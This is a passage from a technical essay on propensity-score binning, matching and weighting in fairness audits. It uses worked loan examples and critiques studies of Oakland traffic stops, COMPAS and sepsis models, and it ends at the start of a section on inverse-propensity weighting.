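Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an applicant's chance of approval is 1 − e(x). The variance of the scores is 1/12, so the disparity is −(1/12)/0.25, or −33.3 percentage points. With five equal-width bins, the variance within each bin is 0.2²/12, or 0.0033, which gives the following gaps.

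| Scores | Protected share | Mean score, protected | Mean score, others | Spurious gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 10% | 0.133 | 0.096 | −3.7 points |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 30% | 0.311 | 0.295 | −1.6 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50% | 0.507 | 0.493 | −1.3 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 70% | 0.705 | 0.689 | −1.6 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 90% | 0.904 | 0.867 | −3.7 |

The true gap is zero at every score, but the spurious gaps average −2.4 points, about 7 percent of the raw disparity. They are nearly three times as large in the end bins as in the middle one. The scores vary equally within every bin, so the gaps are larger at the ends only because pₖ(1 − pₖ) is smallest there. An auditor could easily misread this pattern as evidence that the lender is hardest on protected applicants at the two ends of the scale.

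The error can be much larger if decisions change abruptly inside a bin. If the lender approved everyone with a score below 0.9 and nobody above it, it would approve 47 percent of the protected applicants in the top bin and 75 percent of the other applicants in that bin. The table would show a 28-point gap even though the lender treats people with equal scores identically.

The rule of thumb that five bins remove about 90 percent of the bias comes from the statistician William Cochran, who reported in 1968 that they remove at least that much for many continuous distributions. *Reducing Bias in Observational Studies Using Subclassification on the Propensity Score* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1984) has an appendix on how much bias binning removes. In the example above, five bins remove 93 percent.

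The bias left after binning can be large relative to the gap the auditor is looking for, because the raw disparity can be many times larger than that gap. Lunceford and Davidian (2004), in *Stratification and weighting via the propensity score*, simulated a treatment with a true effect of 2 and estimated the effect with five equal bins and a correct model for the scores. Their estimates were 9 to 28 percent too low, depending on how strongly the characteristics affected treatment and outcome. A rough calculation from the formulas used to simulate the data gives an unadjusted error of about 5 in the worst case, so the bins removed about nine tenths of the error, but what remained was more than a quarter of the true effect.

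A larger sample doesn't help if the number of bins stays the same. With 1,000 people per sample, the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect in 10 to 49 percent of samples. With 5,000 people, they contained it in at most 0.3 percent, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. Using ten bins reduced the bias by roughly 65 percent, but the intervals from 5,000 people still contained the true effect only 19 to 55 percent of the time. Audits of algorithms are particularly at risk of this error because they may cover millions of decisions.

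An auditor can test for the error by doubling the number of bins. Halving a bin's width divides the variance of its scores by about four, so a spurious gap usually shrinks quickly while a real one stays roughly the same. In the example with evenly spread scores, ten bins reduce the average spurious gap from 2.4 points to 0.7. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) mentions a greedy rule that uses as many bins as possible while each still contains members of both groups, since the estimate is otherwise undefined. *Robust Estimation of Propensity Score Weights via Subclassification* (Wang and Zhou, 2016) shows that as the number of bins grows without limit, binning turns into weighting by the inverse of the score. The drawback of narrower bins is that each one contains fewer people.

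Another remedy is to fit a regression within each bin to adjust for the remaining differences in characteristics. When Lunceford and Davidian did this with a regression of the correct form, the bias fell below 3 percent. Leaving out an important characteristic raised the bias to about 4 to 12 percent, still less than without any regression.

The drawback is that the auditor has to model the decisions as well as the scores, and a wrong model can produce a false effect. Ridgeway (2025), in *L9 Boosted propensity score estimation*, simulates 200 people for whom a treatment had no effect. The outcome was especially high for people who had both of two characteristics, and a regression that left out this combination found a significant effect of −0.79. In a second simulation, where the characteristics were unrelated to treatment, the same omission did almost no harm. Regression is therefore safer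 inside bins, where the groups are already similar, than across the whole pool. *Eliminating residual confounding in the stratified estimator via smoothing* (2026) proposes another alternative, smoothing along the score.

### Bins with too few people to compare

The bins at the ends of the scale contain few members of one group. In the earlier table of 2,000 loan applicants, the top bin held 360 protected applicants, with an approval rate of 30 percent, and only 40 others, with a rate of 40 percent. The standard error of the gap is

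√(0.30 × 0.70 / 360 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 40) = 0.081.

The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 16 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from −26 to +6 points. The 40 other applicants account for over 90 percent of the variance, so adding more protected applicants would hardly improve the estimate.

The next table gives the margin for every bin. The last column shows the minimum detectable gap, the smallest true gap that the audit would have an 80 percent chance of finding significant at the 5 percent level. This gap is about 2.8 times the standard error.

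| Bin | Protected | Others | Gap | 95% margin | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest scores) | 40 | 360 | 0 | ±13 points | 19 points |
| 2 | 120 | 280 | 0 | ±10 | 14 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 0 | ±10 | 14 |
| 4 | 280 | 120 | −5 | ±11 | 15 |
| 5 (highest scores) | 360 | 40 | −10 | ±16 | 23 |

None of these gaps is statistically significant, and neither is the within-bin part of the disparity, which is −5 points with a margin of 7. If these were real data, the auditor could not yet say that the lender treats applicants in the top two bins unequally. Reliably detecting a 10-point gap in the top bin would take a little over 10,000 applicants in total. The gaps of zero are just as uncertain. In the bottom bin, the audit could miss that the lender approves protected applicants 13 points less often than the others.

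Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, recommends calculating the minimum detectable disparity for each subgroup. Ferrara uses the term "no-power zone" for cases where the data are insufficient to reject the hypothesis that the system is fair. The usual practice of comparing each disparity with a fixed threshold flags noise in small groups and misses significant disparities in large ones.

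Very small groups can also make the margin of error misleading. Ridgeway analyses 326 people convicted of murder in Florida in 1976 and 1977. If the victim's race is the only characteristic in X, the cases fall into two bins. Where the victim was Black, 103 of the murderers were Black and 9 were White, so the propensity score for being Black is 0.92. Courts sentenced 6 of the 103 Black murderers to death and none of the 9 White murderers, a gap of 5.8 percentage points.

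The usual formula gives this gap a margin of error of only 4.5 points, so the gap appears significant. But the formula treats a rate of zero among nine people as if it were exact. If those nine had faced the same 5.8 percent risk as the Black murderers, there would still have been a 58 percent chance that none was sentenced to death. Ferrara's framework avoids this problem by using the standard test for large groups and Bayesian inference for small ones.

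An auditor who tests every bin is also more likely to find a gap by chance. With a 5 percent error rate per test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23 percent for five independent bins and 64 percent for twenty. The simplest correction is to divide the error rate by the number of bins. With five bins, this widens the margin of error in the top bin from 16 to 21 points.

Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, offer a less crude correction. They repeatedly resample the audit data with replacement and measure how far each subgroup's disparity differs from its original value. They scale these differences for subgroup size and record the largest one in each sample. The 95th percentile of these recorded values sets margins that hold for all subgroups at once. The scaling is essential because an early version of the method without it gave margins too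 wide to be useful for small groups.

They use a more lenient standard for flagging a disparity than for certifying that a subgroup has no serious disparity, because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a false certificate. The standard for flagging limits the expected share of flags that are false. In one test, they examined 58 subgroups, defined by race, gender and age, among 6,781 people whom the COMPAS algorithm had rated for their risk of reoffending. They flagged subgroups whose rate of false high-risk ratings was more than 5 percentage points above average, and kept the expected share of false flags at or below 10 percent. The method compares every subgroup with one common target, so an auditor would have to adapt it to compare the two groups within each propensity bin.

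### Badly estimated scores

So far we have assumed that the scores are correct, but an auditor has to estimate them. Some estimation errors do little harm when the bins hold equal numbers of people because, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* points out, the model only has to put people in the right order. If a model places every score too close to 0.5 but keeps the order, each bin will contain the same people as it would with the correct scores.

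*Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) uses simulated data with missing responses to compare binning with weighting, which uses the scores' exact values. When the model for the scores was right, binning removed less bias than weighting, but its typical error, counting both bias and chance variation, was smaller. When the model was wrong, binning was more biased than weighting in samples of 200 but less biased in samples of 1,000, because only weighting's bias grew with the sample size.

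An error in the order is more serious. Suppose a lender approves 20 percent of low-income applicants and 80 percent of middle- and high-income applicants, regardless of group.

| Income | Protected | Others | True e(x) | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 200 | 0.33 | 20% |
| Middle | 300 | 100 | 0.75 | 80% |
| High | 100 | 200 | 0.33 | 80% |

Protected applicants are most common at middle incomes, so a logistic regression in which the score can only rise or fall steadily with income will show no relationship. It gives everyone a score of 0.5, which puts them all in one bin. In that bin, the lender approves 68 percent of protected applicants and 56 percent of the others, a spurious gap of 12 percentage points in favour of the protected group. Binning by the true scores produces two bins, with no gap in either.

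Two common checks would miss this error. The first is calibration, which means that among people with an estimated score of 0.5, for example, half are protected. The faulty model passes because 500 of the 1,000 applicants are protected. The second check compares the two groups' average incomes, which are equal if the three income levels are equally spaced. The auditor would find the problem only by comparing the full income distributions, which show that 60 percent of protected applicants have middle incomes, against 20 percent of the others. Adding the square of income to the regression would fix the scores.

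Rosenbaum and Rubin note that one group often varies more than the other. Their example is the 1954 trial of the Salk polio vaccine. In the part of the trial without random assignment, the parents of children who volunteered were better educated than the parents of control children, and their education varied less.

A model can also fit the data too closely. Suppose X consists of many characteristics that have nothing to do with group membership, and half of the applicants are protected, so everyone's true score is 0.5. A very flexible model can still memorise individual applicants, and might give protected people scores near 0.9 and the others near 0.1. The bins would then separate two comparable groups, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that they did not overlap.

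Cross-fitting prevents a person's own group membership from influencing their score. The auditor divides the applicants into, say, five parts, fits the model on four, uses it to score the fifth, and repeats until everyone has a score. But each model is fitted on fewer people, and the five models differ slightly, so the auditor should recheck the balance within bins.

Some fitting to the particular sample is useful, however. Lunceford and Davidian prove that, in large samples, weighted estimates vary less with estimated scores than with the true ones. In one of their simulations with five bins, adding three characteristics that predicted the outcome but not the treatment reduced the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.184 to 0.151 without changing the bias. An auditor can therefore gain precision by including legitimate factors that affect the decision, even if they are equally common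 in both groups.

### Boundaries that change the result

The auditor also has to choose the bin boundaries, and this choice can change the result considerably. In the table of 2,000 loan applicants, the gaps in the top two bins were −5 and −10 points. If the auditor merges these bins, the lender approves 234 of 640 protected applicants and 76 of 160 others, a gap of −10.9 points. The merged gap is larger than either original gap because a larger share of protected applicants is in the top bin, where approval rates are lower for both groups. It is also statistically significant, with a margin of 8.6 points, although neither original gap was.

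Neither of the bottom two bins has a gap in approval rates, but merging them creates one. In the merged bin, the approval rate is 72.5 percent for protected applicants and 75.6 percent for the others.

An auditor who tries several sets of boundaries and reports the most striking one can therefore produce a false finding without altering any data. The simplest safeguard is to fix the boundaries before looking at the decisions, and then report the results for a few alternatives as well. Auditors can also use margins of error that hold for every possible interval at once. Cherian and Candès did this in a different setting, when they tested prediction ranges that were supposed to contain the true value 90 percent of the time. They calculated bounds for 1,275 overlapping intervals of an input variable that ranged from 0 to 5. With 95 percent confidence, the prediction ranges contained the true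 value at least 80.2 percent of the time in every interval of length 1. Margins that hold for every interval are wider than margins calculated for a single interval.

Sometimes someone else chooses the bin boundaries before the auditor receives the data. *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues, 2026) discusses organisations that publish characteristics such as income only in bands. In its example, 16 people from two equally large groups are sorted by income into four bands of four. The lowest band contains three people from one group and one from the other. Extending that band to include the six people with the lowest incomes gives three from each group.

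Asudeh and colleagues propose choosing boundaries so that every band has the same mix of groups, to avoid biasing models that others train on the data. This would harm a propensity audit. If every income band had the same share of protected-group members, income bands alone would give everyone the same propensity score, and the auditor couldn't adjust for income at all. A lender who based decisions on exact incomes would then appear to treat similar people unequally. The auditor should ask for exact values where privacy allows.

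### A plot that needs no bins

*A graphical method of cumulative differences between two subpopulations* (Tygert, 2021) describes a method that uses no bin boundaries. It compares people with those whose scores are nearest to theirs and adds up the differences.

1. Sort everyone by propensity score, breaking any ties with tiny random changes.
2. Divide the sorted list into blocks, starting a new block whenever the group changes. The blocks then alternate between protected people and others.
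3. Calculate the mean decision in each block.
4. Compare each block, except the first and last, with the average of the two blocks beside it, which both belong to the other group. Always subtract in the same direction, here protected minus others.
5. Add up these differences from the lowest score to the highest, and divide each running total by the number of differences.
6. Plot the running totals from left to right, starting at zero.

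The following table applies these steps to seven blocks of invented applicants.

| Block | Group | Approved | Average of neighbouring blocks | Difference | Running total ÷ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Others | 100% | | | |
| 2 | Protected | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Others | 100% | 75% | −25 points | −5 |
| 4 | Protected | 50% | 100% | −50 | −15 |
| 5 | Others | 100% | 25% | −75 | −30 |
| 6 | Protected | 0% | 50% | −50 | −40 |
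| 7 | Others | 0% | | | |

The slope of the plot over any stretch is the average gap in that stretch. Here the line is flat for the first comparison and then falls by 40 points over the remaining four fifths of the horizontal axis, so the average gap there is −40/0.8, or −50 points. The height of the line at a point does not measure the gap there, because it depends on everything to the left.

Comparing each block with neighbours on both sides also removes much of the error that wide bins cause. If approval rates fall steadily as scores rise, the block below will have a slightly higher rate and the block above a slightly lower one, so the two differences largely cancel.

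Tygert summarises the plot in one number with the Kuiper statistic, which is the highest point of the line minus the lowest. In the example it is 40 points. *Cumulative differences between subpopulations versus body mass index* (Tygert, 2024) explains that this equals the largest total difference over any interval of scores. The auditor therefore doesn't have to choose an interval, and the significance test accounts for the search across all of them. If there were no real gaps, the line would wander at random, and its typical distance from zero would be proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of differences. A triangle at the left edge of the plot shows how large a deviation would be significant at about the 95 percent level.

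Tygert tested the method on artificial data with 6,451 differences and known jumps in the gap at high scores. A conventional chart with ten bins smoothed out the jumps. A chart with fifty bins showed some sign of them but was too noisy at low scores. The cumulative plot showed the jumps clearly and stayed readable at low scores. Its Kuiper statistic was nearly eight times the expected random variation.

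Many readers will be unused to reading the plot's slopes, and an auditor may still need a table to tell a lender which applications to review. The plot also can't make up for a shortage of comparable applicants. If 360 protected applicants share a range of scores with 40 others, that range can contain at most 81 alternating blocks, and the average gap there remains about as uncertain as before.

### Selection that the records miss

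A gap can also vary with the propensity score because of something the auditor hasn't measured. The sociologists Richard Breen, Seongsoo Choi and Anders Holm warned in 2015 that ordinary selection bias can look like an effect that differs between people with high and low propensity scores.

Suppose a lender serves three towns, each with equal numbers of protected people and others. Half of each group have savings. The lender approves 70 percent of applicants with savings and 50 percent of those without, regardless of group. The lender's reputation deters some protected people without savings from applying, more so in some towns than in others. Everyone else applies. The auditor's records show each applicant's town but not whether they have savings.

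| Share of protected people without savings who apply | Propensity score | Protected applicants with savings | Approved, protected | Approved, others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 67% | 63% | 60% | +3 points |
| 25% | 0.38 | 80% | 66% | 60% | +6 |

In towns where protected applicants are rarer, a larger share of them have savings, so the table seems to show that the lender favours protected applicants, especially in those towns. Using more applicants, narrower bins, perfectly estimated scores or a cumulative plot would not remove this pattern.

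The spurious gap in each bin is the effect of the missing factor multiplied by the difference in how common it is between the groups. In the third town, this is 20 × (0.80 − 0.50), or 6 points. An auditor can also work backward to find the difference in savings that would explain the observed pattern, and judge whether it is plausible. This gives a range of possible conclusions instead of a single answer. Ridgeway makes a similar point about the Florida murder cases, where the records omit the victim's age and relationship to the murderer, and whether the killing was intentional. Any of these could reverse the apparent racial difference in death sentences.

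### Training models on propensity bins

Developers who use propensity bins to train a model can build these errors into its decisions. Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) wanted to remove unfair differences between groups from a model's predictions while keeping differences that legitimate characteristics could justify. They estimated propensity scores from the legitimate characteristics alone and sorted people into five bins. They then fitted a linear model to minimize squared error while requiring the same average prediction for both groups in every bin. This requirement leaves only the composition part of a disparity. They tested the method on predicting crime and on correcting differences between batches of data.

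Ogura and Takeda (2020), in *Convex Fairness Constrained Model Using Causal Effect Estimators*, object that five bins may be too few. If the bins are wide, the groups inside each bin still differ in legitimate characteristics, so the method removes differences it was meant to keep. In the example with evenly spread scores, it would force the 3.7-point gaps in the end bins to zero, although those gaps reflect only legitimate characteristics.

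Ogura and Takeda describe three situations in which using more bins, the obvious solution, fails. In the first, one group is much larger than the other, for example by nine to one, so some narrow bins contain only one group and have no difference to set to zero. In the second, the estimated scores predict group membership almost perfectly, which has the same effect. In the third, the model has few characteristics. Each bin adds one equation that the model's weights must satisfy, so with four characteristics and five bins, the only solution is generally to give every characteristic a weight of zero, and the model's predictions then ignore the characteristics.

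These objections are more serious for training than for auditing. An auditor can set aside a bin that contains only one group, but a developer who drops the requirement for that bin lets the model use characteristics that aren't legitimate reasons for treating the people in it differently.

Ogura and Takeda replace the separate requirements for each bin with a single one, which uses propensity-score weights to make the groups comparable across the whole dataset. They prove that, for predicting numbers, both methods achieve a smaller squared error than a model that must eliminate the raw disparity. In their experiments, the new method was sometimes fairer and more accurate than the binned one. But because the single requirement applies only to the average gap, a model could meet it by favouring protected people with low propensity scores and disadvantaging those with high scores, which separate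 requirements for each bin would rule out.

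## Matching people across groups

Matching replaces bins with pairs of people from different groups who have nearly the same propensity score. The auditor then averages the difference in decisions over all the pairs. Each pair acts as a very narrow bin, so matching removes most of the error that wide bins cause. In the earlier example where the chance of approval was 1 − e(x), five bins produced spurious gaps of up to 3.7 percentage points. If the two scores in every pair differed by at most 0.01, the spurious gap could not exceed 1 percentage point. But matching drops people who have no close counterpart, so the result describes only those who remain.

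### Choosing the pairs

In nearest-neighbour matching, the auditor pairs each person in the protected group, one at a time, with the available person from the comparison group who has the closest score. Most researchers also set a maximum distance, called a caliper, and drop anyone with no potential partner within it. They must also decide whether one person can be in several pairs. According to *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment*, the most common version uses one-to-one pairs and a caliper, without reuse.

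These choices can completely change the result. In the invented table of 2,000 loan applicants, the raw disparity was −21 points, of which the within-bin part was −5. Suppose everyone in a bin has the same score and the auditor picks partners at random from that bin.

| Rule | Protected applicants matched | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| No caliper, no reuse | 1,000 | −21.0 points |
| Partners from the same bin, no reuse | 520 | −1.9 |
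| Partners from the same bin, reuse allowed | 1,000 | −5.0 |

The first rule just reproduces the raw disparity, because both groups have 1,000 people and everyone gets a partner. The second rule forms only as many pairs in each bin as the smaller group has members there. It drops 320 of the 360 protected applicants in the top bin, where the lender treats them worst, so the average gap looks small. The third rule keeps every protected applicant and recovers the within-bin part of the disparity. But the 40 other applicants in the top bin each appear in nine pairs on average, so the estimate of that bin's gap is no more certain than before.

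*On the inconsistency of matching without replacement* (2019) explains that the estimate from the first rule stays biased even with a larger sample, and that ordinary confidence intervals do not reflect the bias. At high scores, protected people outnumber the others, so some of them have to be matched with people who have lower scores. A caliper prevents these poor matches, but it changes whom the result describes, so the auditor should report how many people it removed and from which part of the scale.

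Without reuse, the order of matching also matters. Suppose two protected applicants have scores of 0.50 and 0.52, two others have scores of 0.51 and 0.54, and the caliper is 0.03. An auditor who starts with the applicant at 0.50 and matches each to the nearest available score forms two pairs. One who starts with the applicant at 0.52 pairs them with the applicant at 0.51, which leaves the applicant at 0.50 without a match inside the caliper. *Instability of estimation results based on caliper matching with propensity scores* notes that earlier simulations found only a modest effect of order on accuracy, but an auditor has a single dataset and can easily check how much the result changes with the order.

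### Drivers stopped in Oakland

Matching is most informative when people make the decisions. A police officer can see the driver, so officers may treat similar drivers from different groups differently, and the gap between those groups need not be zero after matching.

*Assessing the Effect of Race Bias in Post-Traffic Stop Outcomes* (Ridgeway, 2006) examined what happened to drivers after police in Oakland, California, stopped them. It used records of 7,607 stops between June and December 2003, the same records used in *Assessing Racial Profiling More Credibly* (Ridgeway and Riley, 2004). Its comparison of outcomes includes 3,703 Black drivers and 3,033 others.

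Police stopped Black drivers and other drivers in different circumstances. Ridgeway reported in a 2005 talk of the same title that 32 percent of the stops of Black drivers were in East Oakland, compared with 14 percent of the stops of other drivers. Stops of Black drivers were also about twice as likely to occur between midnight and 4 a.m., and less likely to be for dangerous driving. Ridgeway estimated the probability that a driver was Black from features such as the driver's age and the location, time and reason of the stop.

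Ridgeway weighted the non-Black drivers instead of pairing them with Black drivers. Each received the weight e(x) / (1 − e(x)), which Qureshi and colleagues later gave to men. This resembles matching with reuse, since a driver whose stop was typical of Black drivers' stops counts several times and one whose stop was untypical counts for little. In a second talk, *Analysis of Post-Stop Outcomes* (2005), Ridgeway calls the weighted drivers "matched". After weighting, 33 percent of their stops were in East Oakland. This share and the other features were close to those of the Black drivers. The uneven weights reduced precision, leaving the 3,033 weighted drivers only as informative as 1,689 equally weighted ones.

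| Outcome | Black drivers | Non-Black drivers, matched | Non-Black drivers, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | 68% | 70% | 79% |
| Consent search | 2.2% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Stop under ten minutes | 47% | 53% | 66% |

Matching shrinks the citation gap from 11 points to 2. The margin of error is about 2.7 points by the usual formula, so the remaining gap could be due to chance. Ridgeway and Riley's earlier summary put the remaining gap at 4 points, so the exact figure is uncertain, but with either figure, most of the raw gap came from where, when and why police stopped people. Matching also shrinks the gap in short stops, from 19 points to 6, but 6 points is about twice the margin of error.

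The measured disparity in pat-downs depends on the comparison group. Officers patted down 2.7 percent of Black drivers and 2.9 percent of matched non-Black drivers, but only 0.4 percent of matched White drivers. The non-Black group includes Hispanic and other minority drivers, whose rates must have been much higher than those of White drivers. An auditor who compared Black drivers only with all non-Black drivers would have missed the difference between Black and White drivers. White drivers made up about 14 percent of those stopped (Ridgeway 2007, *A Collection of Methods for Racial Profiling Analysis*), so their pat-down rate is imprecise and probably reflects only a handful of searches.

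Ridgeway and Riley may understate the racial difference in stop length because they adjusted for what happened during the stop, including whether officers searched the driver. If officers search Black drivers more readily than White drivers, and searches take time, this adjustment removes part of the effect of race.

An unrecorded factor could also produce a gap that remains after matching. When Ridgeway repeated the analysis in Cincinnati, 45 percent of Black drivers in 2005 had stops of under ten minutes, compared with 47 percent of matched non-Black drivers and 60 percent of unmatched ones. Invalid licences might account for the remaining 2-point gap, since 23 percent of Black drivers had them, compared with 7 percent of White drivers.

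A more basic objection is that the records cover only people whom police have already stopped. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, name Ridgeway's study among those with this limitation. If officers stop Black drivers on slight grounds but White drivers only on serious ones, the stopped White drivers will have given more cause for a search. Equal search rates would then conceal bias, and better matching on the recorded features might not reveal it. Knox and colleagues reanalysed police stops in New York. An analysis that ignored bias in the stops attributed 10 percent of the force used against Black and Hispanic people to discrimination, while their corrected estimate was 39 percent.

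Ridgeway and Riley had separately tested the decision to stop. Officers can see a driver's race more easily in daylight, so racial profiling should raise the Black share of stops then. In Oakland, that share was 50 percent in the hour before sunset and 54 percent in the hour after, the opposite of what profiling would produce, although the difference was not significant. This makes the objection less serious for Oakland than for New York, but the test covered only moving violations around sunset. As noted earlier, Gaebler and colleagues also show that conclusions about the later decision can remain valid despite biased stops if subset ignorability holds.

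### Counterparts for testing algorithms

Researchers have since applied matching to algorithms. In *Counterpart Fairness*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argue that ordinary fairness measures combine people who have an equivalent in the other group with people who don't. They measure disparities only between comparable people from different groups, whom they call "counterparts" and find in two steps.

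First, they match on the propensity score. Then, because people with the same score can differ in their characteristics, they choose each person's partner from among these matches by a second measure of distance,

s(x, x′) = (x − x′)ᵀ W (x − x′),

where x and x′ are the two people's characteristics. The matrix W determines how much a difference in each characteristic counts, and an algorithm learns it from the data. Finally, a paired t-test divides the average difference in the model's predictions by its standard error, to judge whether chance could explain it.

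Wang and colleagues tested the second step on the records of 990 Black and 9,254 White intensive-care patients with sepsis. Before matching, the two groups differed significantly on 10 of 16 characteristics. Matching on the score alone reduced this to 5, and adding the distance measure reduced it to zero. Significance tests are a poor check of balance, but the differences themselves also shrank for 14 of the 16 characteristics, so the second step seems to help.

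The first step may contribute little because its caliper, the 90th percentile of the score differences over all possible pairs, would let nine in ten pairs pass. The learning step also needs care because setting W to zero, which treats everyone as identical, would achieve its goal, as printed, of minimizing the total distance between partners.

The next table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the average predictions for Black and White people. The sepsis model predicts the type of breathing support a patient receives, and the COMPAS model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

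| Data | Everyone | Counterparts | People without counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis patients | 3.5 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| COMPAS | 27.5 | 44.2 | 21.8 |

Both gaps between counterparts were significant (p < 0.001). Wang and colleagues conclude that the models are biased against similar people and that including the rest of the population makes this bias harder to detect.

The increase for sepsis patients is weak evidence of this. The figure of 5.8 varied by 3.8 points over five splits of the data, which is more than the increase. These are also absolute gaps, so a gap in favour of Black patients in one sample can't cancel a gap in favour of White patients in the next. Under a formula that Wang and colleagues derive for the whole population, the expected absolute gap with 50 pairs and predictions that have a standard deviation of 20 points is about 3 points, even if the true gap is zero.

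The COMPAS gap is too large to dismiss in this way, but it is puzzling because a group-blind model should give nearly equal predictions to matched people with the same inputs. As with a gap inside a bin, either the model used race or the matched people still differed in its inputs. Rerunning the model with only the recorded race changed in each file would show which explanation is right.

Wang and colleagues excluded two other datasets, Adult and German credit, because the groups' propensity scores did not overlap at all. In the Adult data, their model appeared to predict race perfectly from characteristics such as age, working hours and capital gains, which is hard to believe. They used a random forest, a very flexible model, so the lack of overlap might disappear with cross-fitting.

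### When the matched gap is always zero

In *Whence Is A Model Fair?*, Peng and three co-authors reached almost the opposite result. They divided test data into matched and unmatched people for eight combinations of dataset and protected characteristic, drawn from six datasets. Among matched people, the disparity in predictions was zero in all eight. For sex in the Adult data, it fell from 19 points to zero, but the matched people were only 19 percent of the test set. Peng and colleagues conclude that matching can locate the people for whom a model is unbiased.

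Good matching compares people with similar inputs, so a group-blind model would come close to this result whether or not it was fair. Chance should still leave small gaps. The smallest dataset describes 297 heart patients, and each test set included about 89 of them, enough for at most 44 pairs. A single pair with different predictions would move the gap by more than 2 percentage points. Such pairs can cancel out, but are unlikely to do so almost perfectly in all eight combinations.

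A likely explanation is that the matching did not use a propensity score for group membership. In the algorithm as printed, the "propensity model" is trained to predict the class label, such as having a high income, instead of the protected characteristic. According to the study's discussion of its limitations, the predictive model's own probabilities are also used to identify a person's neighbours. If so, matched partners have nearly the same predicted chance of a good outcome and almost always fall on the same side of the cutoff, so the gap would be zero by construction.

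Matching people on the model's output could miss even open discrimination. Suppose a model estimates each person's chance of a good outcome, adds 20 points if the person is a man, and approves anyone above 50 percent. A woman and a man with identical files might get 45 and 65 percent, so the model would approve only the man. The test would never compare these two. It would pair the man with a woman who also got 65 percent but has a much stronger file, and it would find no gap in approvals.

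Peng and colleagues can't have run the algorithm exactly as printed. It calculates the scores but never uses them, and instead finds neighbours by the distance between their characteristics. It also puts each matched person's neighbour into the unmatched set, which would leave only one group in the matched set and no disparity to calculate. If the real code matched on characteristics, it compared people with similar inputs, so small gaps would again be expected unless the model relied heavily on group membership itself. The zeros are therefore better explained by the matching than by the models' treatment of the groups.

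Measures that depend on the true outcome did not fall to zero in the same way. The average odds difference, which averages the gaps in true and false positive rates, fell in five of the eight combinations and rose in three. This is consistent with matching equalising predictions but not outcomes.

Peng and colleagues also infer that matched people don't suffer discrimination and that unmatched people are more likely to. Neither conclusion follows. The lender who rejects everyone with a propensity score above 0.5 would reject both a protected applicant with a score of 0.6 and her perfect match, but it would still be rejecting her for resembling the protected group. The lack of a match shows only that the data contain no suitable comparison. A bank that doubled its test set would find matches for some people who had none before, though its decisions about them would not change.

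Peng and colleagues based a correction called FairMatch on this inference. It changes the cutoffs for each group, but only among unmatched people. The results were mixed. Applied to a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, FairMatch reduced the racial disparity from 20 points to 3 and accuracy from 66 to 65 percent. In data on a Portuguese bank's customers, the disparity between age groups stayed at 11 points while accuracy fell from 90 to 85 percent. Even the successes don't show that unmatched people were the victims, since separate cutoffs can reduce a disparity no matter whom they apply to. A better test would be to apply the same correction to a random set of equally many people and see whether it worked less well.

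### Can discarding people make the groups less alike?

King and Nielsen argue that matching on the propensity score can increase the imbalance it is supposed to remove. They distinguish two kinds of experiment. In a completely randomised experiment, chance alone decides who gets the treatment, so the groups may differ. In a fully blocked experiment, the researcher pairs people with identical characteristics and then randomises within each pair, which rules out differences in those characteristics. Matching on the characteristics themselves imitates the blocked experiment, but matching on the score imitates only the completely randomised one.

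Their main concern is that tightening the caliper too far can make the groups less similar. At first, tightening helps by removing people with no real counterpart. Once the remaining partners have almost equal scores, the small differences in their scores have little to do with their characteristics, so discarding the worst pair is like discarding one at random. The typical squared difference between two groups' means is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of people, so going from 1,000 pairs to 250 doubles the typical difference.

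King and Nielsen illustrate this with four people, a man and a woman in each group, so the groups are perfectly balanced. If the researcher keeps one random person from each group, the two people kept have a 50 percent chance of being of opposite sexes, which would make the groups as different as they can be.

Wan objects that King and Nielsen measure imbalance by the distance between partners and ignore its direction, even though the differences between partners cancel out on average. In the example of four people, the differences in the two possible mixed pairs do cancel out. But an auditor usually has only one result, and random discarding still makes any single result less reliable.

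King and Nielsen simulated 1,000 datasets, each containing 50 people from a blocked experiment, 50 from a randomised one, and 50 with no counterparts. Matching on characteristics and matching on the propensity score both discarded the people without counterparts first. Matching on characteristics then discarded people from the randomised experiment before those from the blocked one, but matching on the score discarded people from both experiments together, losing many of the best pairs.

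The claim that score matching causes bias is more doubtful. To measure bias, King and Nielsen fitted 512 regression models to the matched data and took the largest estimate. Wan and *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching* (2026) both criticise this as cherry-picking, since the largest of many estimates tends to be too high even if each is correct on average. King and Nielsen reply in effect that researchers do choose among their results, often without realising it. Many do, but an auditor can largely avoid the problem by choosing the method in advance and comparing the groups' mean decisions without a regression.

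It is also unclear whether matching on characteristics would serve auditors better. *On the inconsistency of matching without replacement* points out that when researchers don't reuse partners, requiring people to be alike in more detail worsens the shortage of partners. King and Nielsen themselves accept that the paradox is avoidable when the groups start out very different, though they doubt that any method can draw very useful causal conclusions from such data. They add that their results don't necessarily count against bins or weighting.

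In an audit, the groups often start out very different, so discarding some people is likely to help. The auditor can tighten the caliper until the groups' characteristics stop becoming more alike, and can do this before looking at any decisions. King and Nielsen reviewed 230 applied studies and found that only 6 percent checked the balance and adjusted the matching in response.

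## Reweighting by the inverse of the propensity score

Inverse-propensity weighting keeps everyone, including people whom matching would drop for lack of a close counterpart. Each member of the protected group gets a weight of 1/e(x) and everyone else gets 1/(1 − e(x)), so people whose characteristics are unusual for their group get the most weight.

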